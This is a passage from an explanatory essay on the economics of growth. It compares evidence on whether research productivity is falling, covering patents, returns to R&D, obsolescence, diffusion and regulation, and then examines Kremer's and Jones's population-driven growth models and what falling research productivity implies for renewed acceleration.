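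Fort and colleagues found the same puzzle as Bloom and colleagues. In their data, research spending, adjusted for consumer-price inflation, rose by a factor of 2.9, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. They then tested four possible meanings of "ideas are getting harder to find."

Patents per dollar of research rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, so fewer patents per dollar cannot explain the decline in research productivity. Citations per dollar rose too. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell sharply, but they still finished above where they started. These figures adjust research spending for consumer prices, which is a cautious choice. Dividing by skilled wages instead, as Bloom and colleagues do, would make research effort grow less and patents per unit of effort rise more.

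It could also mean that extra research has become less effective. Fort and colleagues estimated the percentage by which a firm's patents rise when its accumulated research spending rises by 1%. This elasticity rose from 0.26 in 1977–81 to 0.48 in 2012–16 (their appendix gives 0.51 for the last period). A firm with 10% more accumulated research spending therefore had about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and nearly 5% more at the end. The elasticities were also mostly flat or rising when they measured research by payroll, such as payroll at research laboratories. All the elasticities are below 1, so a firm that doubles its research still gets less than twice as many patents.

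A third possibility is that firms everywhere patent less than they used to for the same research. Fort and colleagues looked for such a decline in 18 sets of estimates and found a statistically significant one in only two. But one of those two is the most direct comparison, between patents and research spending. They concede that patents grew substantially more slowly than research spending alone would have predicted, and that this gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to find.

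That decline also means the rising elasticity alone can't show that ideas have become easier to find. If the line relating patents to research gets steeper but starts lower, an extra 10% of research brings a larger percentage gain in patents, but a firm with a small budget may get fewer patents than it once would have.

Finally, Fort and colleagues found that patents do more for growth than they used to, not less, as this view might suggest. When a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17. The link is much weaker, though still fairly steady, when they look at total sales and adjust for hiring.

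### Why listed companies mislead

Like many researchers who study American firms, Bloom and colleagues used companies listed on the stock market, because these have to publish their accounts. Fort and colleagues find that patents per research dollar were lower at the end of the period than at the start among listed companies, but higher among all firms.

Listed companies have become less representative of American invention. More firms now stay private, and the share of patents that Fort and colleagues could match to listed companies fell from 63% to 55%. Patenting also moved out of manufacturing, which produced 78% of patents in the late 1970s and 30% in the 2010s. Manufacturing's share of breakthroughs fell even further, from 73% to 12%, as software, telecommunications and professional services took its place. Someone who follows only listed companies, or only manufacturers, could mistake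 these shifts for a decline in research productivity.

This weakens the company evidence in Bloom and colleagues, but not their evidence from crops, chips and national totals. Even among listed companies, citations and breakthroughs per dollar rose.

### The growth that patents don't explain

If ideas are plentiful and still help the firms that have them, something else must have held growth down. Fort and colleagues divided the sales growth of patenting firms into the part that their patents predict, the part that hiring predicts, and the rest. The table gives their results in percentage points for each five-year period, with small rounding differences.

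| Period | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | From other factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents predict between 1 and 4 points of growth in every period, with no downward trend. The last column falls from 19 points in 1987–92 to slightly below zero after 2007. That column is a remainder, which includes the effects of recessions, regulation, changes in competition and anything firms gain from one another's ideas, so we can't tell from it what caused the fall.

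This remainder has also declined less steadily than the paper's title, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, suggests. It was lowest in the first period, and its peak in 1987–92 is partly an artefact, because the Census data on finance begin only in 1992. For sales per worker, the growth left over after accounting for patents rose until the early 1990s, then fell back to about its 1977–82 level. Growth became harder to find after the 1990s, but not clearly harder than in the late 1970s.

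Another difference is that Fort and colleagues mostly count new patents, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. Rising patents per dollar, like Klüppel and Knott's results, are therefore evidence against a β above 1 but not against diminishing returns in Bloom and colleagues' sense.

Fort and colleagues reply that the growth rate of the total patent stock also rose over the period. But research productivity would have stayed constant only if that rate had risen about as much as research did, nearly threefold.

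If each patent instead represents a percentage improvement, as in Kortum's model, the finding is a more serious problem for the depletion view. That model explains flat patenting, but in the new data patents grew faster than research.

### Research pays more but goes out of date sooner

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) compared firms' research directly with productivity at their factories, without relying on patents. They used more than 670,000 yearly observations of individual plants from Census data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. Through 1991, a firm that did twice as much research had about 0.7% higher TFP the following year. After 2008, the difference was about 1.3%.

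They also estimated the marginal return, the extra yearly output a firm gets from one more dollar of accumulated research. The estimate depends on how quickly research loses its commercial value. If research loses 15% of its value a year, the return rose from 8.8% before 1992 to 23.5% after 2008. If it loses 30%, the return rose from 16.0% to 48.3%. The return more than doubled at every rate of loss they tried, though it dipped in the 1990s.

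Firms should keep spending more on research until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost, so a return this high needs explaining. Ando and colleagues ruled out several explanations because interest rates fell, tax treatment became more generous, and scientists' pay didn't rise relative to other workers'. They concluded that research must be going out of date faster. One of their examples is VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program launched in 1979, which faced more than 18 rivals and lost its lead to Lotus after 1983.

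To check this, they looked at how firms respond to their rivals' research. Firms do less research when competitors do more, and this effect strengthened over time. They used it to estimate that yearly obsolescence rose from about 12% before 1992 to 32% after 2008. The estimates are imprecise and depend on the assumption that firms cut research because they expect rivals to make their products obsolete.

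Ando and colleagues suggest that net returns, after subtracting obsolescence, may not have risen, but their own table makes this doubtful. Using the estimated obsolescence rate for each period, the gross return rises from about 7% to about 50%, and the net return from about −5% to almost 20%. A negative return would mean that firms lost money on additional research for years, so the levels are probably unreliable. The rise in gross returns is better established than any claim about net returns.

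### One firm's gain and another's loss

A firm can earn a high return on research that adds little to the economy. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from a spreadsheet program. A rival develops a slightly better one, takes all the customers and earns $11 million a year. Together, the two companies earn only $1 million more than before. Economists call the other $10 million of the rival's earnings business stealing. If firms overtake one another more often, each can find research very profitable while the economy advances by small steps.

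Replacing old products with better ones is also how economies grow. Two winners of the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, built a theory of growth on this "creative destruction", according to the prize's background paper. However, Ma's *Obsolete Firms* finds that firms have substantially lower growth and productivity after their technology becomes obsolete.

Faster obsolescence also means that firms need more research just to maintain the value of their past research. A firm whose past research is worth $100 million must spend about $12 million a year to maintain that value if obsolescence is 12%, and $32 million if it is 32%. Ando and colleagues cite a growth model that two of them developed, in which rising obsolescence temporarily lowers economic growth even though research productivity hasn't declined. *Technology Overload?* (Basihos, 2025) instead models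 faster replacement of equipment. In its model, productivity rises at first, but growth later slows because workers can't learn new skills fast enough.

But ideas also have spillovers, which are benefits that other firms get without paying for them. The social return counts gains and losses to everyone, and most estimates put it well above the private return. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (Okumura, 2026) compares several of these estimates. In 2013, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen estimated a social return to research of 55.0% and a private return of 20.7%. Lucking and colleagues estimated 57.7% and 13.6% in 2019. Okumura's own method gives a social return 6.24 times the private one, mainly because it credits innovators with less of what they take from rivals.

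So business stealing doesn't cancel most of the gains from research. It could help explain weak growth only if it has increased or spillovers have shrunk. Either change would narrow the gap between social and private returns, but the gap is wider in the 2019 estimate than in the 2013 one, though two estimates are too few to establish a trend.

### What might be weakening the effect of ideas

Large firms may use research defensively. They can patent around their products to keep competitors out, which would raise the number of patents without helping anyone else produce more. *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) discusses how incumbents can also hire researchers to keep them from inventing something for a challenger. Fort and colleagues find that companies with over 10,000 workers produced 59% of breakthroughs in the 1990s and around 70%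 at the end of the period they studied. They suggest that these companies may be excluding competitors from their ideas, but the companies may instead have become better at research.

Ideas may also raise growth less because the best firms no longer gain customers as quickly. If one firm is twice as productive as its only rival and its market share grows from half to three quarters, average productivity rises by a sixth, even though neither firm has improved. Asterisk describes a study by Decker and colleagues in which American firms' own productivity kept growing at the same rate as before, but less productive firms gained market share. Okumura cites seemingly contrary evidence from Baqaee and Farhi, who credit about half of American TFP growth from 1997 to 2015 to a shift towards firms with high markups, meaning prices well above cost. High markups aren't the same as high productivity,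 but these results make it hard to blame market concentration in general.

The best-supported cause is that ideas spread more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Akcigit and Ates compared this with changes in taxes, research subsidies and the cost of starting a firm. They found that lagging firms catching up more slowly, which they call a fall in knowledge diffusion, explained almost all of the decline in business dynamism, including rising concentration and fewer new firms. Asterisk objects that their model contains only the chance that a lagging firm catches up, and that this chance could fall for other reasons. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) suggests two: frontier technology may have become too advanced for other firms to adopt, or patents may block them.

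Regulation can also delay new technology. *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) gives the example of automated track inspection on freight railways, which regulators were slow to allow although it improves safety. It also cites an estimate by Coffey and colleagues that federal rules have reduced American growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year since 1980. But most of that loss comes from lower investment, which doesn't count towards TFP growth. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, published by EIG, the think tank where Goldschlag works, cites research in which Goldschlag and Tabarrok found that federal regulation alone could not explain declining dynamism. Policy changes are also unlikely to account for the overall slowdown, according to the IMF article.

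Research institutions may also be at fault. *Below the Surface* (2026) describes a study of 65 million papers, patents and software products, which found that small teams tend to disrupt a field while large teams develop existing ideas. As teams grow, more research becomes incremental. In very large fields, it may also be hard for new ideas to get attention. But if institutions are steering researchers towards smaller ideas, the problem lies in the first step, from research to ideas, not in the markets that Asterisk blames.

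These causes would need very large effects to explain the whole decline. In Romer's model, the near-tripling of research spending after 1977 would have nearly tripled growth, from about 2% a year to almost 6%. The causes would therefore have had to remove about four percentage points of growth by the 2010s. Even the estimate for regulation, which is probably too high for this purpose, is only a fifth of that.

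### How far the evidence answers its critics

The most obvious objection is that patents are not the same as ideas. Firms keep some inventions secret, and many improvements can't be patented. Fort and colleagues admit that patentable ideas may have become easier to find while other, more important ideas became harder to find. They reply that this is less of a worry because the link between patents and growth has stayed steady. This only partly answers the objection, since patents predict just over a quarter of patenting firms' growth. Ando and colleagues avoid the problem by not using patents.

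Patent offices may also have lowered their standards, or firms may have started to patent more trivial inventions. Wu and colleagues list a study of 2.9 million American patents that found the average patent became less disruptive between 1977 and 2005, though such citation measures have the faults already described. Fort and colleagues answer this objection better, because their elasticities allow for changes that affect all firms in a period, and many more worthless patents should have weakened the link between patents and growth.

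Their count of patents per dollar has no such protection. The breakthrough measure doesn't fully solve the problem either, because it removes each year's average before ranking patents, so it would not show a decline in novelty shared by all patents.

Neither paper measures spillovers across the whole economy. In Fort and colleagues' estimates, any benefit that all firms get from others' ideas is part of the unexplained remainder. They name declining spillovers as a possible reason the remainder fell, and call measuring spillovers the natural next step. Ando and colleagues estimate how rivals' research affects a firm's own research spending, which captures part of the harm from competition but not the total effect on output. They also measure output by inflation-adjusted revenue, so a firm that uses research to charge higher prices can appear more productive.

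The data in both papers also begin in the late 1970s, so they can't show whether ideas were getting scarcer between the 1930s and the 1960s, when Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell about fivefold.

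## View four: growth stopped accelerating when population stopped rising with income

Economists who hold this view accept that research has become harder. They think growth stopped accelerating because richer societies began to have fewer children, so new ideas no longer led to more people and more researchers.

### The ideas feedback loop

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two older ideas. One is Thomas Malthus's claim that population grows until it uses up the gains from better technology. The other is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. Because ideas are nonrival, more inventors can improve everyone's technology faster.

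In Kremer's model the amount of land is fixed, so crowding lowers output per person. The size of the drop depends on land's share of output, γ (gamma), which is roughly the share of the harvest that goes to the landowner. If γ = 1/3, doubling the number of people on the same land lowers output per person by about a fifth.

Suppose a farming society with γ = 1/3 takes 400 years to improve its technology by 10%.

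1. Each person now produces 10% more.
2. Births outnumber deaths because people are better off, and population grows.
3. The land gets more crowded, so output per person falls. By the time population has risen by 33%, output per person is back where it started, and population stops growing.
4. A third more people are now looking for ideas. If each is as likely to find one as before, the next 10% improvement takes 300 years instead of 400.

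The next improvement takes about 225 years. Growth accelerates even though nobody has become cleverer or, in the long run, richer. Economists call the income at which births just match deaths "subsistence", though it can be well above starvation.

China and India seem to be counterexamples, because they had huge populations but produced little research for their size. Kremer allows that poor people may have less chance to invent things, so a sudden rise in population could slow technological progress by making everyone poorer. At γ = 1/3, this would happen only if each person's chance of inventing something rose faster than the cube of income. The feedback between population and technology would still work over long periods, because in the model population grows as technology improves, which keeps income about the same.

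Ideas cross borders, so Kremer's model describes the world as a whole, not single countries. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was richer, because it was better at using technology that others had invented.

### How growth can accelerate while ideas get harder to find

The example above assumes that research never gets harder. If β is instead 3, a 10% improvement in technology makes the next one 33% harder, since 1.1 cubed is about 1.33. Population is also 33% larger, so the two effects cancel, and every improvement takes 400 years.

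If land's share is a quarter, crowding does less harm, and the same improvement supports 46% more people. The next improvement is still only 33% harder, so it takes about 364 years. Growth accelerates even though each person finds ideas more slowly than before.

The general condition takes three steps to derive:

1. Output per person is A × P^(−γ), where P is population. If people multiply until output per person returns to subsistence, P must grow in proportion to A^(1/γ).
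2. If a fixed share of people look for ideas, the number of researchers, S, also grows in proportion to A^(1/γ).
3. In the idea production function, S^λ therefore becomes A^(λ/γ), which gives

growth of A = constant × A^(λ/γ − β)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, that is, if λ/γ is greater than β. The table shows how the growth rate changes each time technology doubles, with λ set to 1.

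| Land's share, γ | Population after A doubles | Growth rate at β = 0.5 | Growth rate at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 8 times | 5.7 times | unchanged |
| 1/4 | 16 times | 11 times | 2 times |
| 1/10 | 1,024 times | 724 times | 128 times |

Using the published modern estimate of β, 3.1, Davidson calculates that growth accelerates only if land's share is below 0.32, so a share of one third is almost exactly at the threshold. Farming societies probably met this condition. Kremer considers one third a generous estimate, because landlords usually took less than half the crop from sharecroppers and even very poor economies did some work besides farming. When counting capital separately, Kremer tries a share of 0.1, which is well below the threshold.

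The modern estimate may also be too high for earlier centuries. It comes from American research spending since the 1930s, and there are no comparable records of the time farmers and craftsmen spent improving their tools. Davidson reports that Charles Jones, in earlier work, settled on a β of 0.5 as the best fit to population and income over the past 10,000 years. Kremer gets 0.6, with λ at 1.2, but only by assuming that population growth of 1% a year could sustain technology growth of 2% a year indefinitely. Jones's accounts of American growth, described below, suggest that it could not.

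If β did rise from about 0.5 to 3, harder discovery may explain much of what this view attributes to smaller families. Davidson disagrees because the models "comfortably" predict acceleration even with the modern estimate. They do if land's share is 0.1, but they predict no acceleration if it is a third. If it is a quarter, growth still accelerates, but each doubling of technology only doubles the growth rate, whereas with β at 0.5 it would multiply it elevenfold. Davidson's case against the depletion view therefore depends on land's share, which is not known precisely.

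### How the demographic transition broke the loop

In the simplest model, population adjusts to better technology immediately, so income never rises. Kremer's fuller version limits how fast population can grow and makes its growth depend on income. As poor people become richer, population grows faster, but beyond some level of income its growth slows. The possible reasons Kremer cites include higher wages, which mean that parents, especially women, give up more pay when they spend time on children, and better education.

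In this version, the loop eventually ends itself. At first, technology improves so slowly that population easily keeps up. As progress speeds up, population starts to lag, and people become slightly richer. Once technology improves too fast for population to keep up even at its highest growth rate, income rises quickly past the level at which population grows fastest, and population growth falls.

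Davidson dates the break to around 1880, when fertility in the leading economies began to fall although incomes were rising. After that, more output no longer led to more people, though it still led to more ideas to some extent, because richer societies could educate more people and pay more of them to do research.

Davidson also argues that growth would have kept accelerating in the twentieth century, despite steeply diminishing returns to research, if population had kept responding to output. This is true in the simple models, but population would have had to grow implausibly fast. At γ = 1/3, population has to grow three times as fast as technology to bring income back to subsistence. With TFP growing at 1.5% a year, population would have to grow by 4.5% a year, doubling every 16 years. At γ = 0.1, where the condition for acceleration holds most easily, it would have to grow by 15% a year.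 In Kremer's data, world population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s. Even if families had stayed large, births could not have kept economic growth accelerating for much longer.

### How much growth a given population growth can sustain

Once population no longer depends on technology, it grows at some rate of its own, n. Suppose researchers remain a fixed share of the population. Each year their number grows by n, which raises the growth rate of technology by a proportion λn. But if technology grows at rate g, research also gets harder, which lowers the growth rate by a proportion βg. The growth rate stays constant when these effects are equal, so the long-run formula for technology growth becomes

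growth of A = λn/β

With n at 1%, λ at 1 and β at 3, technology grows by 0.33% a year and takes about 210 years to double. Faster population growth would raise technology's growth rate, but that rate would still settle at a constant. The main attraction of Kremer's approach is that the same equation, with the same β, can produce accelerating growth before the demographic transition and steady growth after it. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that exponential population growth ultimately explains the steady growth of income in recent times.

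If n is zero, growth slows gradually toward zero. If technology is growing by 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, it will be 59% more advanced a century later, compared with 170% if growth had stayed at 1%.

### What has driven American growth since 1950

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, while the labour force has grown by only about 1%. By the formula above, income should have grown much more slowly. Jones explains the difference by breaking income growth down into its sources.

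| Source | Percentage points a year | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| More education | 0.5 | People can't spend their whole lives in school |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Better use of talent | 0.3 | It ends when everyone has the job that suits them best |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | The share can't exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | None while population keeps growing |

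Population growth therefore accounts for only 15% to 20% of the total. The other sources can raise growth for decades, but not forever.

Some of these sources of growth are already fading. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, but Americans born in recent decades get hardly more schooling than those born in the 1970s. The share of the population in work rose from about 55% to 62%, largely because more women took jobs. Jones (2023) adds in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that investment in research, software and entertainment has grown from around 1% of American GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%.

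Better use of talent means fewer people are kept out of work they would be good at. The share of American doctors, lawyers and managers who were white men fell from 94% in 1960 to 60% in 2010. Sandra Day O'Connor, who later became the first woman on the US Supreme Court, graduated third in her class from Stanford Law School in 1952, but the only job she could get at a private firm was as a legal secretary.

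If these sources ran out and population kept growing by 1% a year, income per person would eventually grow by 0.3% a year. It would then double about every 230 years instead of every 35.

Jones calls the exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and some of the numbers are close to guesses. The 0.3 points for talent come from a single study, and another study found that American manufacturers had become worse at putting labour and capital to their best use. The split between population and the research share depends on the assumption that 1% more researchers eventually raise technology by a third of 1%. In an earlier calculation by Fernald and Jones, which Davidson cites, the rising research share accounts for 58% of growth since 1950, compared with about 35% in the table.

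These doubts affect the size of the coming slowdown more than its direction, because nearly every plausible split attributes most growth to sources that must level off. Davidson also cites Kruse-Andersen, who used a similar model to project that income per person would grow by an average of just 0.45% a year to 2100, before allowing for slower population growth.

### What happens if population shrinks

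Even population growth of 1% a year is optimistic. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations expects world population to rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Population would grow by about 0.4% a year until the peak, which by the formula above would sustain technology growth of only 0.13% a year. The United Nations puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from its estimate of around 30% a decade earlier.

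These are still the latest UN projections. A new set was due in July 2026, but according to The Overpopulation Project's *World Population Day 2026 offers little cheer* (2026), its release has been delayed until 2027, partly because of cuts to foreign aid.

The peak could come much sooner. More than two thirds of people already live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, according to Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?* The world's population is still rising because the large generations born when families were bigger are reaching childbearing age. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) think that global fertility has probably now fallen below replacement too. Their model projects that population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to Red Star News (红星新闻) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平*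 (2026).

In these models, technology can improve without limit if the number of researchers stays constant. But if a shrinking population makes that number fall at a steady rate, Jones shows that technology approaches a ceiling.

Technology has a ceiling because the amount of research still to come is finite. If the research workforce shrinks by 1% a year forever, all future researchers will do only as much work as today's workforce could do in 100 years. Suppose technology is now growing by 1% a year and β is 3. It can then improve by at most 59% from today's level, which is the gain a constant workforce would make in the next 100 years. If the workforce shrinks by 0.5% a year instead, the ceiling is 91% above today's level.

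Even in Romer's case, where research never gets harder, technology has a ceiling, though a higher one. If the number of researchers fell by 1% a year, technology would level off at about 2.7 times its current level.

In Jones's "Empty Planet" scenario, living standards stop rising while the population shrinks towards zero. A small difference in fertility determines whether this happens. If women have 2.2 children on average, both population and living standards can grow forever, but if they have 1.9, neither can.

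*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) finds that output can outpace a declining population if research contributes strongly enough to growth. This more hopeful result is compatible with Jones's, because income per person also rises in the Empty Planet scenario until technology gets close to its ceiling.

The scenario's bigger weakness is that it assumes the share of people doing research never changes. That may be reasonable over many centuries, but it is probably wrong for the next century.

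### Researchers the world hasn't used yet

Of the world's more than 8 billion people, fewer than 10 million work as researchers, counting part-timers by their hours. Jones concludes that the world is far from running out of people who could search for ideas.

Most of the potential is in countries that used to be too poor to do much research. The United States, Western Europe and Japan together have about a billion people, and China and India each have more than that. Between 2013 and 2016, Tsinghua University in Beijing already produced more of the most highly cited papers in science and engineering than any other university.

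Jones can imagine the number of researchers rising three- or even sevenfold as the world develops. Income per person would then end up 44% or 91% higher than otherwise. If half of that gain arrived within a century, it would add an estimated 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to yearly growth.

Population decline will limit this supply, but probably not soon. The UN expects China to shrink from 1.4 billion people in 2024 to 633 million in 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). It expects India's population to peak at 1.7 billion in the 2060s and then fall by 12% (EcoWatch, 2024). So few people do research today that both countries could employ many more researchers even with smaller populations.

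Rich countries waste talent too. Women were 4% of American inventors in 1976 and 12% in 2020. Jones cites an estimate by Brouillette that removing the barriers women face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to annual American growth over the next century. Bell and colleagues found that children are more likely to become inventors if they grow up around inventors. Girls, children from some ethnic groups and those from poor neighbourhoods have less of this exposure, even when their maths scores are just as good.

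Recruiting from these groups should also avoid some of the fall in researchers' average ability that Ekerdt and Wu found, because these people have been kept out for reasons other than ability.

Adding the highest of these estimates to the 0.3 points from population gives growth of about 1% a year, half the historical rate. Like the gains from education, these gains are temporary. Spread over a century, even a sevenfold rise in the number of researchers is only about 2% a year, less than half the rate at which American research effort has grown since the 1930s. Untapped talent could therefore soften a slowdown, but it is very unlikely to make growth accelerate. Acceleration would require research effort to grow much faster than people can supply it, for example because machines did the research.

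### Do the dates fit?

If the demographic transition ended the acceleration, growth should have stopped speeding up at about the same time or a little later. In the richest countries, fertility began to fall around 1880, and Davidson finds that income per person at the technological frontier has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. This short delay is consistent with Kremer's model, in which technology is likely to keep speeding up for a while after population growth peaks, because research still benefits from the earlier rise in population.

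The figures for the whole world fit this view less well. World population growth rose from 0.8% a year in 1900 to a peak of 2.0% in the 1960s, yet American income grew no faster than before.

Defenders of this view can reply that most of the extra people lived in countries too poor to do much research, as Jones says of China and India in 1970. This is reasonable, but it means counting everyone in the world before 1880 and mainly people in rich countries afterwards, and being free to choose whom to count in each period makes the theory easier to fit to the dates.

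The theory is also hard to test by comparing modern countries. Jones warns against expecting countries with faster population growth to have faster economic growth, because ideas spread between countries. Singapore's growth, for example, doesn't depend only on ideas invented there. That leaves the world as a whole as the only test case, and it has had only one demographic transition. This transition began at about the same time as Gordon's second industrial revolution, so the depletion view fits the dates about as well.

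Kremer's loop may not have caused the earlier acceleration. Davidson notes that most papers on very long-run growth instead emphasise a single structural change around the industrial revolution. If they are right, growth stopped accelerating because that change was complete, and smaller families had little to do with it.

### The slowdowns after 1973 and 2003

Kremer suggested that slower population growth might help explain the productivity slowdown that began in the 1970s. The timing makes this unlikely, because world population growth peaked in the 1960s and the people born after the peak were still children in 1973. Research effort was also still rising quickly, at a long-run average of 4.3% a year.

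Growth can slow even while research effort is rising, if effort doesn't rise fast enough. If TFP was growing by 2% a year during the postwar boom and β is 3, research effort would have had to grow by 6% a year to sustain that rate. With effort growing by 4.3% a year, TFP growth would have fallen towards 1.4%, and Jones's formula for the speed of adjustment implies that half of that fall would have taken about 13 years.

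So the model can explain a gradual decline in growth after the war, but not a sudden break in 1973. That decline would have come from research getting harder faster than the number of researchers grew, not from a fall in births. The demographic transition may explain why growth stopped accelerating around 1900, but not why it slowed seventy years later.

The slowdown since about 2003 fits this view somewhat better, because the growth of research employment slowed at the same time. The change was most striking in Japan, where the research workforce grew by 3.3% a year from 1981 to 2002 but by only 0.5% a year from 2002 to 2015. Deaths there now outnumber births.

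But American productivity growth fell too much and too quickly for slower growth in the number of researchers to explain all of the decline. Across the OECD, growth in research employment fell by about a third, which should eventually lower technology growth by a third as well. With β at 3, half of that decline would take about 19 years, so by 2022 technology growth should have fallen by only about a sixth. TFP growth in American private business actually fell by nearly half, from 1.1% a year between 1990 and 2003 to 0.6% a year between 2003 and 2022. The slower spread of ideas between firms may explain some of the rest of the slowdown.

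## Is falling research productivity evidence against renewed acceleration?

Research productivity has fallen under all four explanations, though by different amounts. The views differ on what a forecaster should conclude from the fall. A steep fall is evidence against renewed acceleration only if it would be less likely if the acceleration of growth had only paused than if it were over.

### When the evidence moves the odds

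We can imagine 200 possible histories of the world in which growth accelerates until about 1900 and then holds steady in the leading economies. The acceleration is over for good in 100 of them and has only paused in the other 100. A forecaster who can't tell which history is ours puts the chance of renewed acceleration at 50%.

Suppose that research productivity falls steeply after 1930 in 95 of the first hundred histories and in 90 of the second. On learning that it did fall, the forecaster can discard the 15 histories in which it didn't. Acceleration resumes in 90 of the remaining 185, so the chance is now 49%. Even if the fall is large and well measured, it barely changes the forecast, because under Bayes' rule the update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, here 95 to 90.

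Both numbers are probably high. Growth is steady in all 200 histories, so research productivity must fall in any history where research effort rises, and societies tend to put more people into research as they get richer, whether or not their growth will accelerate again. A forecaster who has already lowered the chance of acceleration because growth has been steady since 1900 should not count that fact twice. The main new information in the 41-fold fall in research productivity is that research effort rose 23-fold.

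A steep fall in research productivity can still be important evidence. Suppose the only plausible reason for a pause in acceleration were that research effort had stalled. Growth would then be steady because effort was steady, and research productivity would usually hold up. It might fall steeply in only 20 of the second hundred histories. Acceleration would then resume in 20 of the 115 histories that remain after the forecaster learns of the fall, so the chance of renewed acceleration would drop from 50% to 17%.

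The first example is closer to the truth if research productivity was already falling while growth accelerated, because a fall would then be normal even in an accelerating economy. The second is closer if research productivity held steady until the acceleration stopped. So the most useful evidence would be a measure of research productivity before 1900.

### What each person added while growth was accelerating

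Nobody has counts of researchers for those centuries, but population figures allow an indirect estimate of research productivity. If people multiply until they have used up the gains from better technology, population growth shows how fast technology is improving. Dividing that growth by the number of people gives a rough measure of technological progress per person.

Kremer used estimates of world population for 37 periods between 1 million BCE and 1990 to fit a straight line relating the population growth rate in each period to the population at its start. Each extra billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more population growth a year, and the line passed almost exactly through the origin. The line would have been flat if technology had improved at a pace unrelated to the number of people. If land's share of output is a third, technology grows a third as fast as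 population, so every billion people improved it by about 0.17% a year.

The result doesn't depend on the oldest figures, since the slope is 0.54 with data from 200 BCE onwards. Three other sets of population estimates give slopes between 0.50 and 0.82.

A line through zero means the yield per person is constant. This is the best evidence that research productivity held steady while growth accelerated, though the underlying figures are less regular than the line. The last column below divides each growth rate by the population in billions.

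| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BCE | 7 | 0.07% | 9.9 |
| 1000–500 BCE | 50 | 0.14% | 2.8 |
| 1–200 CE | 170 | 0.06% | 0.33 |
| 1500–1600 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.59 |
| 1700–1750 | 610 | 0.33% | 0.54 |
| 1800–1850 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.64 |
| 1900–1920 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.51 |
| 1960–1970 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 0.67 |

From 1500 to 1970 the growth rate rose eightfold, but the yield stayed between 0.33 and 0.72, except in 1600–1650, when the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty kept world population flat. Earlier, between the fourth millennium BCE and the first century CE, the yield fell about thirtyfold. The fitted line hardly reflects this fall because both the line and the ancient growth rates are close to zero.

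A forecaster in the year 1 who had these figures would have seen population multiply 24-fold in four thousand years without any lasting rise in its growth rate. The forecaster could reasonably have concluded that growth would never speed up, but it later did.

This is the nearest thing to a precedent for the modern finding, but it's a weak one. Most of the numbers come from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose estimates before 200 BCE rest on archaeology. Kremer acknowledges that McEvedy and Jones may have filled some gaps by assuming exponential growth. Their figures almost double every thousand years from 4000 to 1000 BCE, which looks like the result of that assumption. A constant growth rate automatically makes the yield per person fall as population rises.

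A different test also suggests a higher yield in ancient times. After the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, listed here from largest to smallest. If more people find more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By 1500, the five regions ranked in technology exactly as they ranked in size, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. Tasmanians lacked the boomerangs and stone-headed tools of mainland Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

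Kremer needs a yield of 3.35 per billion people, more than six times the slope of the fitted line, to get from the sparse population of 10,000 BCE to the Old World's density in 1500. Ancient people may have added more per head than later people did, or the population estimate for 10,000 BCE may be too low.

Some researchers doubt that there was a long acceleration. Ben Garfinkel tests Kremer's claim in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, and Davidson reports that Garfinkel favours a single slow rise in growth between 1500 and 1900. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth rates did rise roughly in line with the size of the world economy. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the old data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with acceleration. If Garfinkel is right, "renewed acceleration" means a second such rise,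 and a single earlier one is little evidence of how likely that is.

### Was there a break in the twentieth century?

The yield per person looks steady for centuries, but Bloom and colleagues find a 41-fold fall in seventy years. At first sight, these findings conflict.

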